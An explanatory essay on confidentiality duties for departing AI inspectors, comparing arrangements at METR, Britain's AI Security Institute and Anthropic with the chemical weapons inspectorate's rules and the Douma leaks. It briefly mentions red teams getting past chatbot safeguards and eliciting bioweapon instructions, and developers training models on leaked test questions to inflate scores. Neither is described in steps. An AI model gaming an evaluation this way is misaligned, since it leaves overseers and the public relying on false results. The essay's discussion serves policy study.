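# Confidential Information Held by Departing AI Inspectors: Secrecy Duties, Job Restrictions and Recorded Breaches

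## What AI inspectors learn and what they can take with them

An AI inspector examines the models and safety practices of AI developers for an outside employer, usually a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute or a private evaluator such as the American nonprofit METR. Inspectors see material that developers keep from the public and from one another, and, like other employees, they change jobs.

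Suppose an inspector has tested unreleased models at three rival developers, A, B and C, and then accepts a job at A. She hands in her laptop, the agency closes her accounts, and she takes no files. But she still knows which of B's training methods failed, roughly when C intends to release its next model, and what the agency plans to test at A in the spring. Whether she may use any of that depends on the law that governs her agency and on what she signed when she joined it, though a breach might go unnoticed.

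Moves between rival AI companies are routine. In January 2026, three early members of the startup Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, and Apple is suing over what it says OpenAI extracted from job candidates. Government testers come from the same pool. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes an institute with roughly 100 staff, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Below the senior leadership, pay is capped at £145,000, and many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some of them called a government "tour of duty". When inspectors leave, their best-paid job is likely to be at a company whose models they have tested.

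### Six kinds of information

The table sorts the information the inspector in the example might hold. The speeds in the last column are rough because they come from reasoning about the event that ends each secret.

| Information | How it can leave | Who gains | How fast it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model | Copying only | Rivals, criminals and states that want to run the model | For a rival, within a model generation or two; for someone bent on misuse, much more slowly |
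| Training methods, including the failures | Memory | Rival developers | Over months or a few years, as others rediscover or publish them |
| Unreleased plans, such as launch dates | Memory | Rivals and investors | All at once, on the day of the announcement |
| Test results | Memory for the headline, copying for full transcripts | Rivals, investors and governments comparing national capabilities | Mostly at release, when outsiders can run their own tests |
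| Unrepaired safety weaknesses | Memory for a general trick, copying for a long attack text | Criminals and states | On repair, unless the next model has the same flaw |
| The inspection plan: a regulator's own information about whom it will inspect, when, and what it will test | Memory for dates and topics, copying for full question sets | The developers due for inspection | Dates lapse after the visit; questions last until the agency replaces them |

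In an account of two attacks on its own systems, METR (2026) ranked the company data it handles by sensitivity. Already published results are at the bottom, followed by unpublished results on public models, and then by the outputs of private models and the credentials that give access to them. The top category is "highly sensitive information", such as architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. A person could remember most of this after a single meeting, whereas METR can lock away files of model outputs and revoke credentials on an employee's last day. The ranking does not include model weights.

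The table includes investors because of a smaller detail in METR's confidentiality policy, excerpted in METR (2026), which warns staff about forecasting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. The policy also warns them against confirming that METR does *not* have access to a particular model, since a listener could work out by elimination which models it does have.

### A terabyte and a sentence

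A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would fill a one-terabyte file. Reciting one weight per second would take about 31,700 years, so no inspector could carry the weights away in memory. To steal them, an inspector would have to copy the file, which would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. A transfer of that size leaves traces, and an agency can rule it out by never holding the file. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators can do even fairly deep testing through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

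An invented example of a finding about training is "Repeating the last tenth of the data three times gave the same gain as doubling the computing budget." That is about a hundred characters, or a hundred bytes, which is one ten-billionth of the size of the weights. An inspector could leave with it as remembered knowledge, meaning what a person knows without keeping any file, without using a network or leaving a record in any log.

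The value of such a sentence depends on how much searching it spares a rival. Suppose B tried twenty training recipes at $5 million each and only one worked. A rival that tries the same twenty in random order will need 10.5 trials on average, at a cost of $52.5 million. If the inspector tells the rival which recipe worked, the rival needs only one trial to confirm it and saves $47.5 million. If she remembers only the names of five failures, the rival has fifteen recipes left to search, needs eight trials on average and spends $40 million, which still saves it $12.5 million. The figures are made up, but they show why a list of failures is worth protecting, even though a developer probably wouldn't think to do so.

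Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several AI companies could inadvertently carry tacit knowledge, the know-how that people find hard to put into words, from one developer to another. Suppose an inspector joins company A, and a colleague there proposes a recipe she watched fail at company B. She must either use B's information to argue against it or let her new employer waste $5 million. She may not remember that her doubt came from what she saw at B.

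Technical access can also reveal secrets about a model that are small enough to memorise. Some evaluators see log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text. Charnock and colleagues explain that with enough of these, an evaluator can work out details of the model's size and internal dimensions, which are only a handful of numbers. Deeper access, to the model's internal states and training signals, could in principle let an evaluator reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights, though that would still require laborious copying.

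A useful secret can fit in one sentence, as a case from 2026 shows. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) confirms that METR, an outside evaluator, read a private version of the same report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary by Brinsa (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. That was useful information for a rival trying to judge Anthropic's pace in August, but by mid-November it was public.

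### Commercial harm and security harm

Commercial harm falls mainly on the developer whose information is leaked. A rival can use the information to save research costs, as in the example of the twenty recipes, or to move its own launch forward and spoil the developer's. Much of this information qualifies as a trade secret, meaning that it is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. A developer can sue over a trade secret but needs evidence that somebody took or used it.

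The inspection plan belongs to the agency, and leaking it does a different kind of damage. A developer that knows the questions in advance can train its model to answer them well, which raises the score without making the model less dangerous. Competitors that took the test honestly then look worse by comparison, which harms them commercially, and the public can no longer rely on the inspection result.

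Leaked security information can harm people who have nothing to do with the industry. A state or a criminal group may learn of a weakness that the developer has not yet repaired, or how to reach the model's weights. An inspector cannot memorise a terabyte of weights, but she may remember where the developer stores them and which employees can access them, and somebody else could then copy them. Charnock and colleagues count knowledge of a company's security architecture among the risks of outside access, along with what evaluators learn about the filters that screen a model's prompts and answers, including how to get round them.

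The British institute's staff hold a good deal of the second sort of information. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and their red team, which plays the attacker, recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute reports such findings to the companies, which then try to fix them. Until a fix works, everyone on the team knows a working method of attack. During a visit by The New York Times, four of the institute's experts got a chatbot to give instructions for making a biological weapon, and the newspaper agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons.

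Outsiders already target testers for their access. In May 2026 attackers probed METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. METR received a tip that the attackers appeared to be after money and may have wanted access to frontier models. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An employee who has just left still knows what she knew on the job, but the organisation's security team no longer watches over her accounts.

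The same information can cause both commercial and security harm if disclosed. A full description of how a developer selects and filters its training data would save a competitor months of work and help an attacker see where the model's safety training is weak. A scheme that protects only trade secrets, or only national security, will therefore tend to leave part of the inspector's knowledge uncovered.

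### Two duties for two problems

A post-employment secrecy duty is a legal duty not to disclose or use confidential information after leaving a job. A statute can create this duty, as can a secrecy agreement, which is a contract in which a staff member promises to keep an organisation's information confidential. A cooling-off period is a fixed time after leaving during which a former official may not take certain jobs or do certain work. British rules for departing officials, for example, can impose one.

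The secrecy duty attaches to the information, so it binds the inspector equally whether she goes to A, a newspaper or a foreign ministry, or retires. It can last as long as the information stays confidential. Breaches are hard to detect. If A drops five recipes from its research programme the month after she arrives, B will probably never hear of it, and if it did, it would have to show that the decision came from her memory and not from A's own judgement. The duty also works badly for tacit knowledge, because a person cannot easily avoid using a hunch whose source she has forgotten.

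A cooling-off period restricts which jobs she can take. The agency can check compliance by finding out where she works, which is usually public, without having to reconstruct a conversation. While she waits, C launches its model, so the launch date is no longer worth anything, and some of what she knows about B's methods becomes outdated. The ban is therefore most useful against the quiet and perhaps unintended use of what she remembers in a new job, which is the kind of leak that a secrecy duty is worst at catching.

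A job ban does almost nothing to prevent a deliberate leak. An inspector can sell an unrepaired weakness to a foreign intelligence service without being on its payroll, and one who passes documents to a journalist takes no new job at all. A ban also doesn't help with information that stays useful after it ends. If the developer has not repaired a flaw after twelve months, the flaw is as useful to an attacker as it was on the inspector's last day. How long a ban would have to be, and how many recruits the agency would lose because of it, depend on how quickly the field moves.

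An agency can also limit what departing staff know. Under a need-to-know rule, staff see only the confidential information their task requires. METR describes its own strict version, which sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Staff call each unreleased model by an animal codename, even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can question the model or read its answers. New staff practise turning away awkward questions in mock interrogations. A METR employee who worked on one developer's model should therefore leave knowing little about other developers' models, provided that the same few people do not move from project to project.

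The rule has a drawback, because experience helps inspectors do their work well. For its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) relied partly on non-public information it had received during an earlier review, and it found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Reviewers without that earlier information would have had less to test the company's argument against. The knowledge that reviewers build up over time also makes them more valuable to a competitor.

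Managed access addresses the problem earlier, by letting an inspector check a fact without seeing or removing the underlying secret. If she needs to confirm that B left certain material out of its training data, for example, B could let her query the dataset but return only counts, so that she learns the answer without seeing the contents. Charnock and colleagues list such controlled querying among the options for fuller disclosure, but they caution that the more ambitious privacy-preserving tools still need to become more efficient at large scale and easier to operate.

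If the agency is an international organisation, its staff usually have immunity from national courts for their official acts, and that immunity can continue after they leave. A prosecutor may then need the organisation to waive immunity, which means agreeing to let a national court try a present or former official for those acts. Without a waiver, courts may be unable to enforce even a clearly written secrecy duty.

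### What outside testers see today

How much secrecy duties and job restrictions matter depends on how much testers learn, which varies sharply from one tester to another. The British institute is among the largest and best funded of the government bodies, yet its researchers receive no information about how companies train and build their top models, and it has no regulatory power, according to The New York Times. Someone who left it would know test results, methods of attack and the institute's own plans, but would know little about training, the subject most valuable to a rival, beyond what can be inferred from a model's behaviour.

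Testers have also had little time. Charnock and colleagues cite the case of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week to test in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Many outside testers could only put questions to a model and read its answers. A short visit gives testers less to remember, which is one reason a developer might prefer it, but it also weakens the test.

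Private evaluators have recently gained much deeper access to AI companies. METR is the closest to the inspector in the example, since it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. It also lists a partnership with the British institute and a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access they provide.

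*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's first work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a pilot of "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures", and calls for formal arrangements with firm commitments on access. Developers still had more power than inspectors for some time after that. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under terms that let the company veto publication and redact any part of their text, though it redacted nothing.

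New terms followed in October 2026. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six members, and they work with company equipment in company offices, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the fullest list of conditions:

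- The evaluators can use internal tools at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk assessors.
- Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.
- The company cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, among them customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures.
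- METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what the redaction removed.

Anthropic compared the arrangement with the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. A company laptop gives Anthropic some control over copying, but not over what evaluators remember from the open conversations. Anthropic says it aims to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. If it succeeds, an evaluator who resigns will know nearly as much about the matters under review as an Anthropic employee who resigns. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and it was in early talks with other organisations.

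In METR's largest study so far, a small team examined whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research over 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and surveys of employees, and interviewed about 15 people. Its access to internal systems and to the unreleased models themselves was still limited.

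Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), rather than only information in the narrow categories announced in October. It removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The assessment quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". By Anthropic's own account, the evaluators have therefore seen information that could help its competitors. Redaction keeps that information out of the published text, but the evaluators still know it, so the company has to rely on whatever secrecy duty binds each of them.

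Testers may also hold information that no developer agreed to give them. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. They had allegedly passed company details, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built, to an outside group that tests AI models, according to an unnamed source cited in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026). That article identifies the three as two safety researchers and a research programme manager, while *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026) describes all three as safety researchers. OpenAI did not name the staff or the group or describe the material, but it told reporters of a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive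 information*.

The information allegedly went from OpenAI to the testers, and the people who lost their jobs worked for OpenAI. The company had fired two other researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he was fired for sharing a safety document with outside researchers. If the 2026 allegation is right, somebody at a testing organisation now knows things about OpenAI's systems that no access agreement covers, and OpenAI may have no contract with that person to enforce.

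## The chemical weapons inspectorate: secrecy after service and the Douma leaks

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that countries comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites, because equipment that makes a pesticide may also be able to make a weapon. To confirm that a plant is harmless, inspectors have to see how it works, and much of what they see is information that competitors would like to have. The governments that negotiated the treaty faced the same problem that AI inspection now raises, and wrote secrecy rules into the treaty itself. Leaks about an alleged chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma later tested those rules.

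### A duty with no end date and a five-year agreement

The basic rules are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, known as the Confidentiality Annex, which is part of the convention. Paragraph 7 forbids the Director-General, the inspectors and all other staff to disclose confidential information they learned on duty, "even after termination of their functions", and sets no end date. Paragraph 9 requires each staff member to sign a secrecy agreement covering their employment and the five years after it.

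The agreement is better read as adding a personal promise to a duty that exists anyway than as limiting that duty to five years. Paragraph 7 would hardly need to mention former staff in such open terms if five years were the limit for everything. OPCW's *Staff Regulations and Interim Staff Rules* repeat the open-ended duty as a condition of employment, alongside the requirement to sign the agreement.

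The personal secrecy agreement matters most in court. Under the 2017 revision of the Policy on Confidentiality, the organisation's more detailed rulebook, the Director-General must review a person's agreement for possible use in legal action (OPCW, 2017). Six years after leaving, a former inspector would therefore still be bound to secrecy, but the OPCW might no longer have a contract under which to sue her. It could still censure her or refuse to rehire her.

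OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which deals with the Douma leaks, describes the agreements more broadly. It states that they remain in effect after a person leaves and mentions no five-year limit. The signed agreements may run longer than paragraph 9 requires, or the limit may have seemed irrelevant because neither former inspector in that case had been gone for two years.

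The most useful rule for cases where an inspector joins a competitor is Regulation 1.6 of the staff regulations. Paragraph 7 of the annex prohibits disclosure, but Regulation 1.6 also forbids staff, at any time, to use unpublished information from their work "to private advantage" or to publish anything based on it without the Director-General's written approval. Suppose a former inspector at a chemical company steers her new colleagues away from a catalyst that she saw fail at another firm. If she never mentions that firm, she could argue that she has disclosed nothing, but she would find it harder to deny using what she knew.

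Paragraph 11 of the OPCW annex also requires the organisation to notify a country at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities there. For inspectors, the notice proposing their appointment meets this requirement. The annex requires no such notice when an employee leaves or takes a job with a company in another country.

If a former inspector reveals confidential information, the OPCW does not have to pay for the damage, because paragraph 22 frees it from liability for any breach of confidentiality by its staff. The European Union, by contrast, can be liable for harm its staff cause. A manufacturer whose valuable process is leaked has to pursue the former inspector, who probably could not cover the loss, or the competitor that received the information. The policy leaves compensation to national governments.

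### What the OPCW treats as secret

The OPCW policy defines information broadly enough to include remembered knowledge. It covers data or knowledge of any kind, regardless of its "physical or intangible character", including what people learn through any of the senses or simply by being at a site. It also lists clothes as a possible source, presumably because they can pick up traces of chemicals.

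Confidential information falls into three levels, according to how much damage its disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give others, including commercial firms. The table gives typical examples, but a government that supplies information can choose a different level for it.

| Level | Expected effect of disclosure | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to the convention, a country or a company | Routine confidential letters between governments and the OPCW; general reports on the results of inspections |
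| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished technical information about production; inspection reports; plans for an inspection, including its goals and travel arrangements |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Process flow diagrams; data on how a process runs; sample analyses; a detailed customer list with the quantity sold to each |

A single scheme therefore covers both commercial and security harm. A customer list can receive the same protection as a national defence secret, and the organisation's own inspection plans are classified one level lower. An AI agency that copied the scheme would put a developer's training recipe at the top level and its own upcoming test questions at the middle level, although the questions might deserve a higher one because a leak would make the test much less useful.

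The OPCW also tries to avoid holding the most sensitive material. Process diagrams and customer lists can stay at the plant, where inspectors consult them during the visit. The OPCW annex forbids inspectors to record information that they come across by accident and that is unrelated to checking compliance. A government may also point out equipment or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, as long as it still demonstrates compliance. These are early forms of managed access, and they reduce the number of files a departing inspector could copy. They do less to limit what the inspector remembers, since a chemist who has studied a process diagram for an hour may remember its one unusual step.

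A need-to-know rule applies inside the headquarters. Each post has a written description of the confidential information its holder may see, and staff store information, where they can, in a form that does not identify the plant it came from. An analyst who never learns which company a temperature reading belongs to has less to offer that company's competitors. Competitors would most want to hire the inspectors who took the reading, because they know which company it belongs to.

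### Seven years, then any employer

The OPCW's staff regulations make departures part of its design. They describe a "non-career organisation" that grants no permanent contracts. A first contract normally lasts no more than three years, and total service is seven years. The Director-General can make exceptions for linguists and locally recruited support staff, and member countries can authorise exceptions for other groups.

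If 140 people work under the seven-year limit and the size of the staff stays constant, at least 20 must leave in an average year, most of them still of working age. The limit brings in people with recent experience and stops anyone from gathering secrets over a thirty-year career, but it also means that people who know secrets regularly enter the job market.

The regulations do little to control where inspectors work after they leave. The articles on staff duties and on leaving the organisation contain no cooling-off period and do not require former staff to report a new job. While employed, an inspector needs permission for regular outside work and must disclose a financial interest in any business she deals with officially. If she resigns from a fixed-term post, she normally gives 60 days' notice. When she leaves, she can ask for a certificate describing her duties, which she could immediately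 show to a chemical company.

The OPCW thus relies almost entirely on the duty of secrecy after employment. A cooling-off period would be hard to combine with the seven-year limit on service, because the organisation would force specialists out and then keep them from the industry that most needs their skills. An AI agency with short contracts would have the same difficulty, and its recruits would also give up higher salaries in the meantime.

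### From suspicion to sanction

The OPCW policy sets out what happens when someone appears to have broken the secrecy rules. A breach includes any unauthorised disclosure, regardless of intent or outcome. A staff member can also violate the rules without disclosing anything, by handling information in a way that creates a clear risk of disclosure.

The Director-General must open an investigation if a member country alleges a breach, or if specific facts support a reasonable belief that someone has violated the rules. A company has no right to demand an investigation, but it can take its suspicions to its government. The Director-General first assesses whether the evidence, if true, could lead a reasonable person to find a violation. If so, investigators collect documents, interview staff in confidence and may consult industry representatives put forward by governments.

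At this stage the Director-General can suspend a serving employee or cut off their access to files, but has no comparable power over someone who has left. The policy requires staff to cooperate but rules out coercion, so if a former inspector declines an interview, the investigators must proceed without it.

The investigation ends in a report, which the Director-General produces in two versions. The full version goes to the people directly involved, including the accused, and any member country can ask for the version with the confidential details removed. If there was a breach, the report assesses how serious it was, based on whether the person acted deliberately, whether she broke her secrecy agreement, what damage followed and whether anybody gained a private advantage, for example over a competitor.

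The Director-General can then impose three sanctions on a former staff member:

- a written censure
- a bar on any future employment at the OPCW
- the loss of financial or other entitlements

The sanctions have limited force against someone with a well-paid job elsewhere. A bar on rehiring matters only to people who might want to return. The policy's example of a financial entitlement is benefits from the Provident Fund, the organisation's own savings scheme, which is being wound down. Since January 2025 only some existing members have continued to pay into it, and the OPCW staff rules provide for dissolving it once its business with them is finished. The United Nations pension fund, which has its own rules and appeal route, has replaced it for other staff.

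Former staff also have less procedural protection than serving staff. Before disciplining a serving employee, the Director-General must normally consult a Joint Disciplinary Committee, one of whose three members is elected by staff. The Director-General can sanction former employees without consulting the committee. They may then appeal to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies.

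### Immunity and national courts

The OPCW depends on governments to impose any penalty harsher than the loss of an entitlement, because it has no criminal court. Its staff have immunity so that a country unhappy with an inspection cannot retaliate by prosecuting the inspector. OPCW policy recognises that former staff may keep this immunity for things they did while in service.

The timing of a leak therefore matters. If an inspector copies files for a rival firm in her last week of service, a prosecutor may need a waiver of immunity before charging her. If she first reveals something a year later, at her new employer's office, the policy's wording gives her no obvious immunity. The prosecutor would still need a national law that makes it an offence to disclose an international organisation's secrets.

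The Director-General can waive immunity only after a serious breach, once an investigation has identified who was responsible and found that the breach caused damage. He must also consult governments in confidence about which country's courts could take the case. The former employee can appeal against the waiver, which adds further delay.

Once the Director-General has waived immunity, a country with jurisdiction should, under the policy, start proceedings if either the Director-General or the country that suffered the breach asks it to. But member countries must take appropriate legal action only "to the extent possible", and they decide for themselves whether their law applies. The policy sets no common offence or minimum penalty. If the former inspector lives in a country outside the convention, the Director-General can only ask the member countries for authority to encourage that country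 to help.

An international AI agency with the same arrangement would be able to enforce its secrecy duty in some countries but hardly at all in others. Departing inspectors could find out where it was enforceable before choosing where to live.

### The Confidentiality Commission

The convention also provides for a Confidentiality Commission with limited powers. Under the OPCW policy, governments nominate and the Conference of member countries appoints its 20 members, four from each of five world regions. The Commission handles confidentiality disputes between a country and the OPCW, those between two countries that choose to use it, and others that the Conference refers to it.

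If a country believes that an inspector disclosed a manufacturer's process and that the Director-General's investigation was too lenient, it can take the dispute to the Commission, which first tries to mediate. If mediation fails, the Commission writes a report with the facts and nonbinding recommendations. It can issue a binding decision only when the dispute is between two countries and both have agreed to arbitration.

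The Commission cannot punish a former inspector or waive her immunity, and she cannot appeal to it against a censure. The manufacturer cannot bring a case in its own name. Even if the Commission finds against the OPCW, the OPCW remains exempt from liability under the annex. The Commission is useful to a company mainly as a way for the company's government to apply pressure, which helps only if the government considers the company's loss worth a diplomatic dispute.

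### The Douma leaks

On April 7, 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to establish whether a chemical weapon had been used, but not by whom. In its final report, published on March 1, 2019, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used as a weapon. In 2023 another OPCW team attributed the attack to the Syrian air force.

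Two inspectors disputed how the mission reached its conclusion. Ian Henderson, whom the OPCW calls Inspector A, helped the mission in Syria but was not a formal member. Brendan Whelan, or Inspector B, was a member of the mission and the main author of an early draft of its interim report. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), a blog article sharply critical of both men, supplies much of the chronology outside the official findings. The table lists the disclosures and what the OPCW's investigators concluded about them.

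| Date | Disclosure | Conclusion in the published investigation report |
|---|---|---|
| From August 2018 | Henderson gives material to university professors | Breach: a USB drive contained Highly Protected documents and images |
| Before the website leak | Henderson shows his own study to at least seven colleagues | Breach: they had no need to know |
| After August 2018 | Whelan, having left, discusses Highly Protected information with OPCW staff | Breach: some had no need to know |
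| About May 13, 2019 | Henderson's study appears on an activist website | Too little evidence that either man sent it |
| October 2019 | Whelan presents evidence to an invited panel in Brussels | No finding |
| November and December 2019 | WikiLeaks publishes ten documents in stages | No finding |

Henderson's study concerned two gas cylinders found in Douma. He thought they had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which implied that rebels had staged the scene. The OPCW investigators found that Henderson enlisted the professors after the mission's leader had told him not to contact outsiders, and that he misled them into thinking the organisation had officially engaged them. He later obtained written permission from a senior official who did not know about the leader's instruction, and told that official he would share only public material. He exchanged drafts with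 the professors through a personal Gmail account.

Whelan's contract ended in August 2018, several months before the final report. In a letter quoted by Whelan (2026), the Director-General, Fernando Arias, later wrote that Whelan had handed over his confidential material by August 3. According to Al-Bab, Whelan used the name "Alex" in October 2019 when he told the panel in Brussels that he had emails, text messages and suppressed drafts. The Courage Foundation, a group close to WikiLeaks, organised the panel. If Whelan did have these documents, the handover had not kept everything inside the organisation.

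The formal investigation ran from July 2019 to February 2020. Arias put his deputy in charge and brought in outside investigators, who interviewed 29 current staff, former staff and outsiders, searched email records and examined the USB drive. The OPCW invited both men to The Hague, at its expense, to comment on the draft report. Henderson did not reply. Whelan set conditions that the OPCW considered inconsistent with its procedures; Al-Bab describes these as questions and demands about procedure and the scope of the investigation. The OPCW recorded both men as refusing to cooperate.

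The investigators concluded that both men had committed deliberate and serious breaches. After seven months, they had not established who sent the study to the website, and Henderson would not name the colleagues he had shown it to. In response, the OPCW planned more training, yearly declarations in which staff confirm their secrecy obligations, and a review comparing its rules with those of six other international organisations. The published report mentions neither a waiver of immunity nor a referral to a national court.

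It does not name the sanctions either. Al-Bab reports that the OPCW censured both men, and Whelan writes that Arias also barred him for life from returning. The bar may have been a harsher penalty than its place in the rulebook suggests, since both men had left the OPCW once before and returned at a lower grade. Henderson had first served for eight years and Whelan for thirteen.

### Correcting the record

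Whelan argues that the OPCW left important evidence out of its final report and ignored him when he objected. In June 2018 he and two colleagues consulted German military toxicologists. By his account, the toxicologists ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths, and the final report mentioned neither their opinion nor the meeting. In *‘Highly Protected’*, Maté (2026), a journalist who has long championed the two inspectors, writes that the Germans thought the victims' rapid collapse and foaming at the mouth did not fit chlorine poisoning.

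Whelan first tried to complain internally. He wrote to Arias in March and April 2019, after leaving, and asked for a private meeting. Arias replied on June 7 and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. In August, Whelan emailed two colleagues who had been with him in Germany. They forwarded the message to Arias's chief of staff, who told them the Director-General's instructions were "to not engage with this person". Whelan learned of that reply years later, when the OPCW submitted it as evidence in his legal case.

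Arias rejected the description of the two men as whistleblowers. Briefing member countries in February 2020, he called them "individuals who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence", according to Al-Bab. He said they had "manifestly incomplete information" and had reached wrong conclusions. The OPCW investigation report supports his claim that their information was incomplete. The mission did most of its analysis in its last seven months, and Whelan left near the start of that period. Henderson never saw the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the assessments of the cylinders by three independent experts. The report also records that Whelan had confirmed in writing that he agreed with the interim report the OPCW released.

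A person who breaks a secrecy duty can be right about the evidence, or can act in good faith and be wrong because he did not see the rest of the file. Another toxicologist, consulted for the 2023 investigation, found the symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that this expert assessed only selected witness accounts and did not address the foaming or the Germans' opinion. If the OPCW published the German assessment and its reasons for setting it aside, outsiders could judge that dispute better than they can from either side's account.

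The OPCW's rules make such a correction difficult for anyone but the OPCW. According to Maté, Whelan was accused of, among other things, including Highly Protected information from the toxicologists in his letters to Director-General Arias. Arias presumably had the right to know it, so the objection must have concerned how Whelan kept or sent it. The OPCW also stressed that the information had not appeared in the published report. This shows only that the OPCW left the material out, which can happen for good or bad reasons, though Maté treats it as an admission of a cover-up.

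The rules make it hard to challenge what a report leaves out. Because the OPCW had not published the toxicologists' opinion, it remained secret, and Whelan could not explain what was missing without revealing it. The more an agency omits from a report, the more secrets a dissenter must disclose to challenge the omission. Even saying publicly that the report had left out important expert advice would arguably have violated the ban on publishing anything based on unpublished information.

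Secrecy was also meant to protect witnesses from Douma, who could face reprisals, and outside experts, whom the OPCW kept anonymous to shield them from pressure. A former inspector who releases a document may unintentionally expose people or mislead readers by being selective. Al-Bab notes that Whelan reportedly described his draft as finding a "non chemical-related event", although the draft listed that as one possibility and did not rule out a chemical attack.

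The disagreement is over whether a dissenter could report to anyone independent. The OPCW instructed Henderson to pass his study to the new team responsible for identifying the perpetrators, so at least one internal route existed. Whelan's complaint was about the leadership's own report, and his route led back to the leadership. Under the OPCW policy, releasing confidential information outside the organisation requires the consent of the country concerned or a decision by the member countries, and the Director-General prepares the proposal.

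An AI agency could give former inspectors a secure way to reach an outside reviewer who is allowed to see the full file. It could also let them state publicly that an omission was unjustified without revealing what was omitted, much as Anthropic now allows METR to do with redactions. Neither would satisfy every dissenter, but with each, fewer people would have to break the rules to be heard.

### The tribunal ruling

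Whelan appealed to the Administrative Tribunal in Geneva and won in about November 2025, more than five years after the sanctions. Al-Bab reports that the judges found a lack of due process and awarded him €20,000 in moral damages. He had first sought €350,000. Whelan says the tribunal also ordered the OPCW to reverse its decision to sanction him. But according to Al-Bab, the tribunal appears instead to have called for the withdrawal of the investigation report, which was still on the OPCW's website in May 2026.

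Whelan regards the ruling as vindication, which is fair as far as the sanctions go. The OPCW lost that case because of how it imposed them. But the ruling did not decide what happened in Douma, and a flaw in the disciplinary process does not show that he kept his duty of secrecy. An agency that gives former staff fewer procedural rights so that it can act quickly risks losing a similar case years later.

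The case also made more internal material public. To defend its decision, the OPCW gave the tribunal the instruction not to engage with Whelan and confirmed what its public report had left out. Whelan and Maté published both in May 2026. By then Whelan had left the OPCW more than seven years earlier, and the treaty requires a secrecy agreement to last five years after departure. If his own agreement ended after five years, the OPCW would have to rely on the open-ended secrecy duty in the treaty and staff regulations to object to anything he discloses now.

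Other leakers cannot count on international tribunals to take their side. Six whistleblower and anti-corruption groups expressed "deep concern and disappointment" over the same tribunal's ruling in a World Health Organization case, in GlobaLeaks' *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon* (2025). The United Nations has a separate court system for its staff. The UN Appeals Tribunal (2025) dismissed the appeal of a former investment officer at the UN pension fund in a case about giving confidential and commercially sensitive information to the media.

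### Leaks that nobody publishes

The Douma leaks involved expert opinions, measurements and drafts about an attack. In the accounts of the case, no chemical company lost a process diagram or a customer list, so the case does not show whether a government would prosecute a former inspector for harming a manufacturer, or how the manufacturer could recover its losses. The leaks mainly damaged the OPCW's credibility, and its investigators cited that damage as a reason for treating the breaches as serious.

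Both inspectors also wanted to change a public conclusion, which made their actions comparatively easy to notice. The OPCW learned of the leak when a document appeared on a website. Its investigators could compare the text with internal files, question the people who had seen drafts and recover the USB drive from the professors, but they could not prove who had passed the study on.

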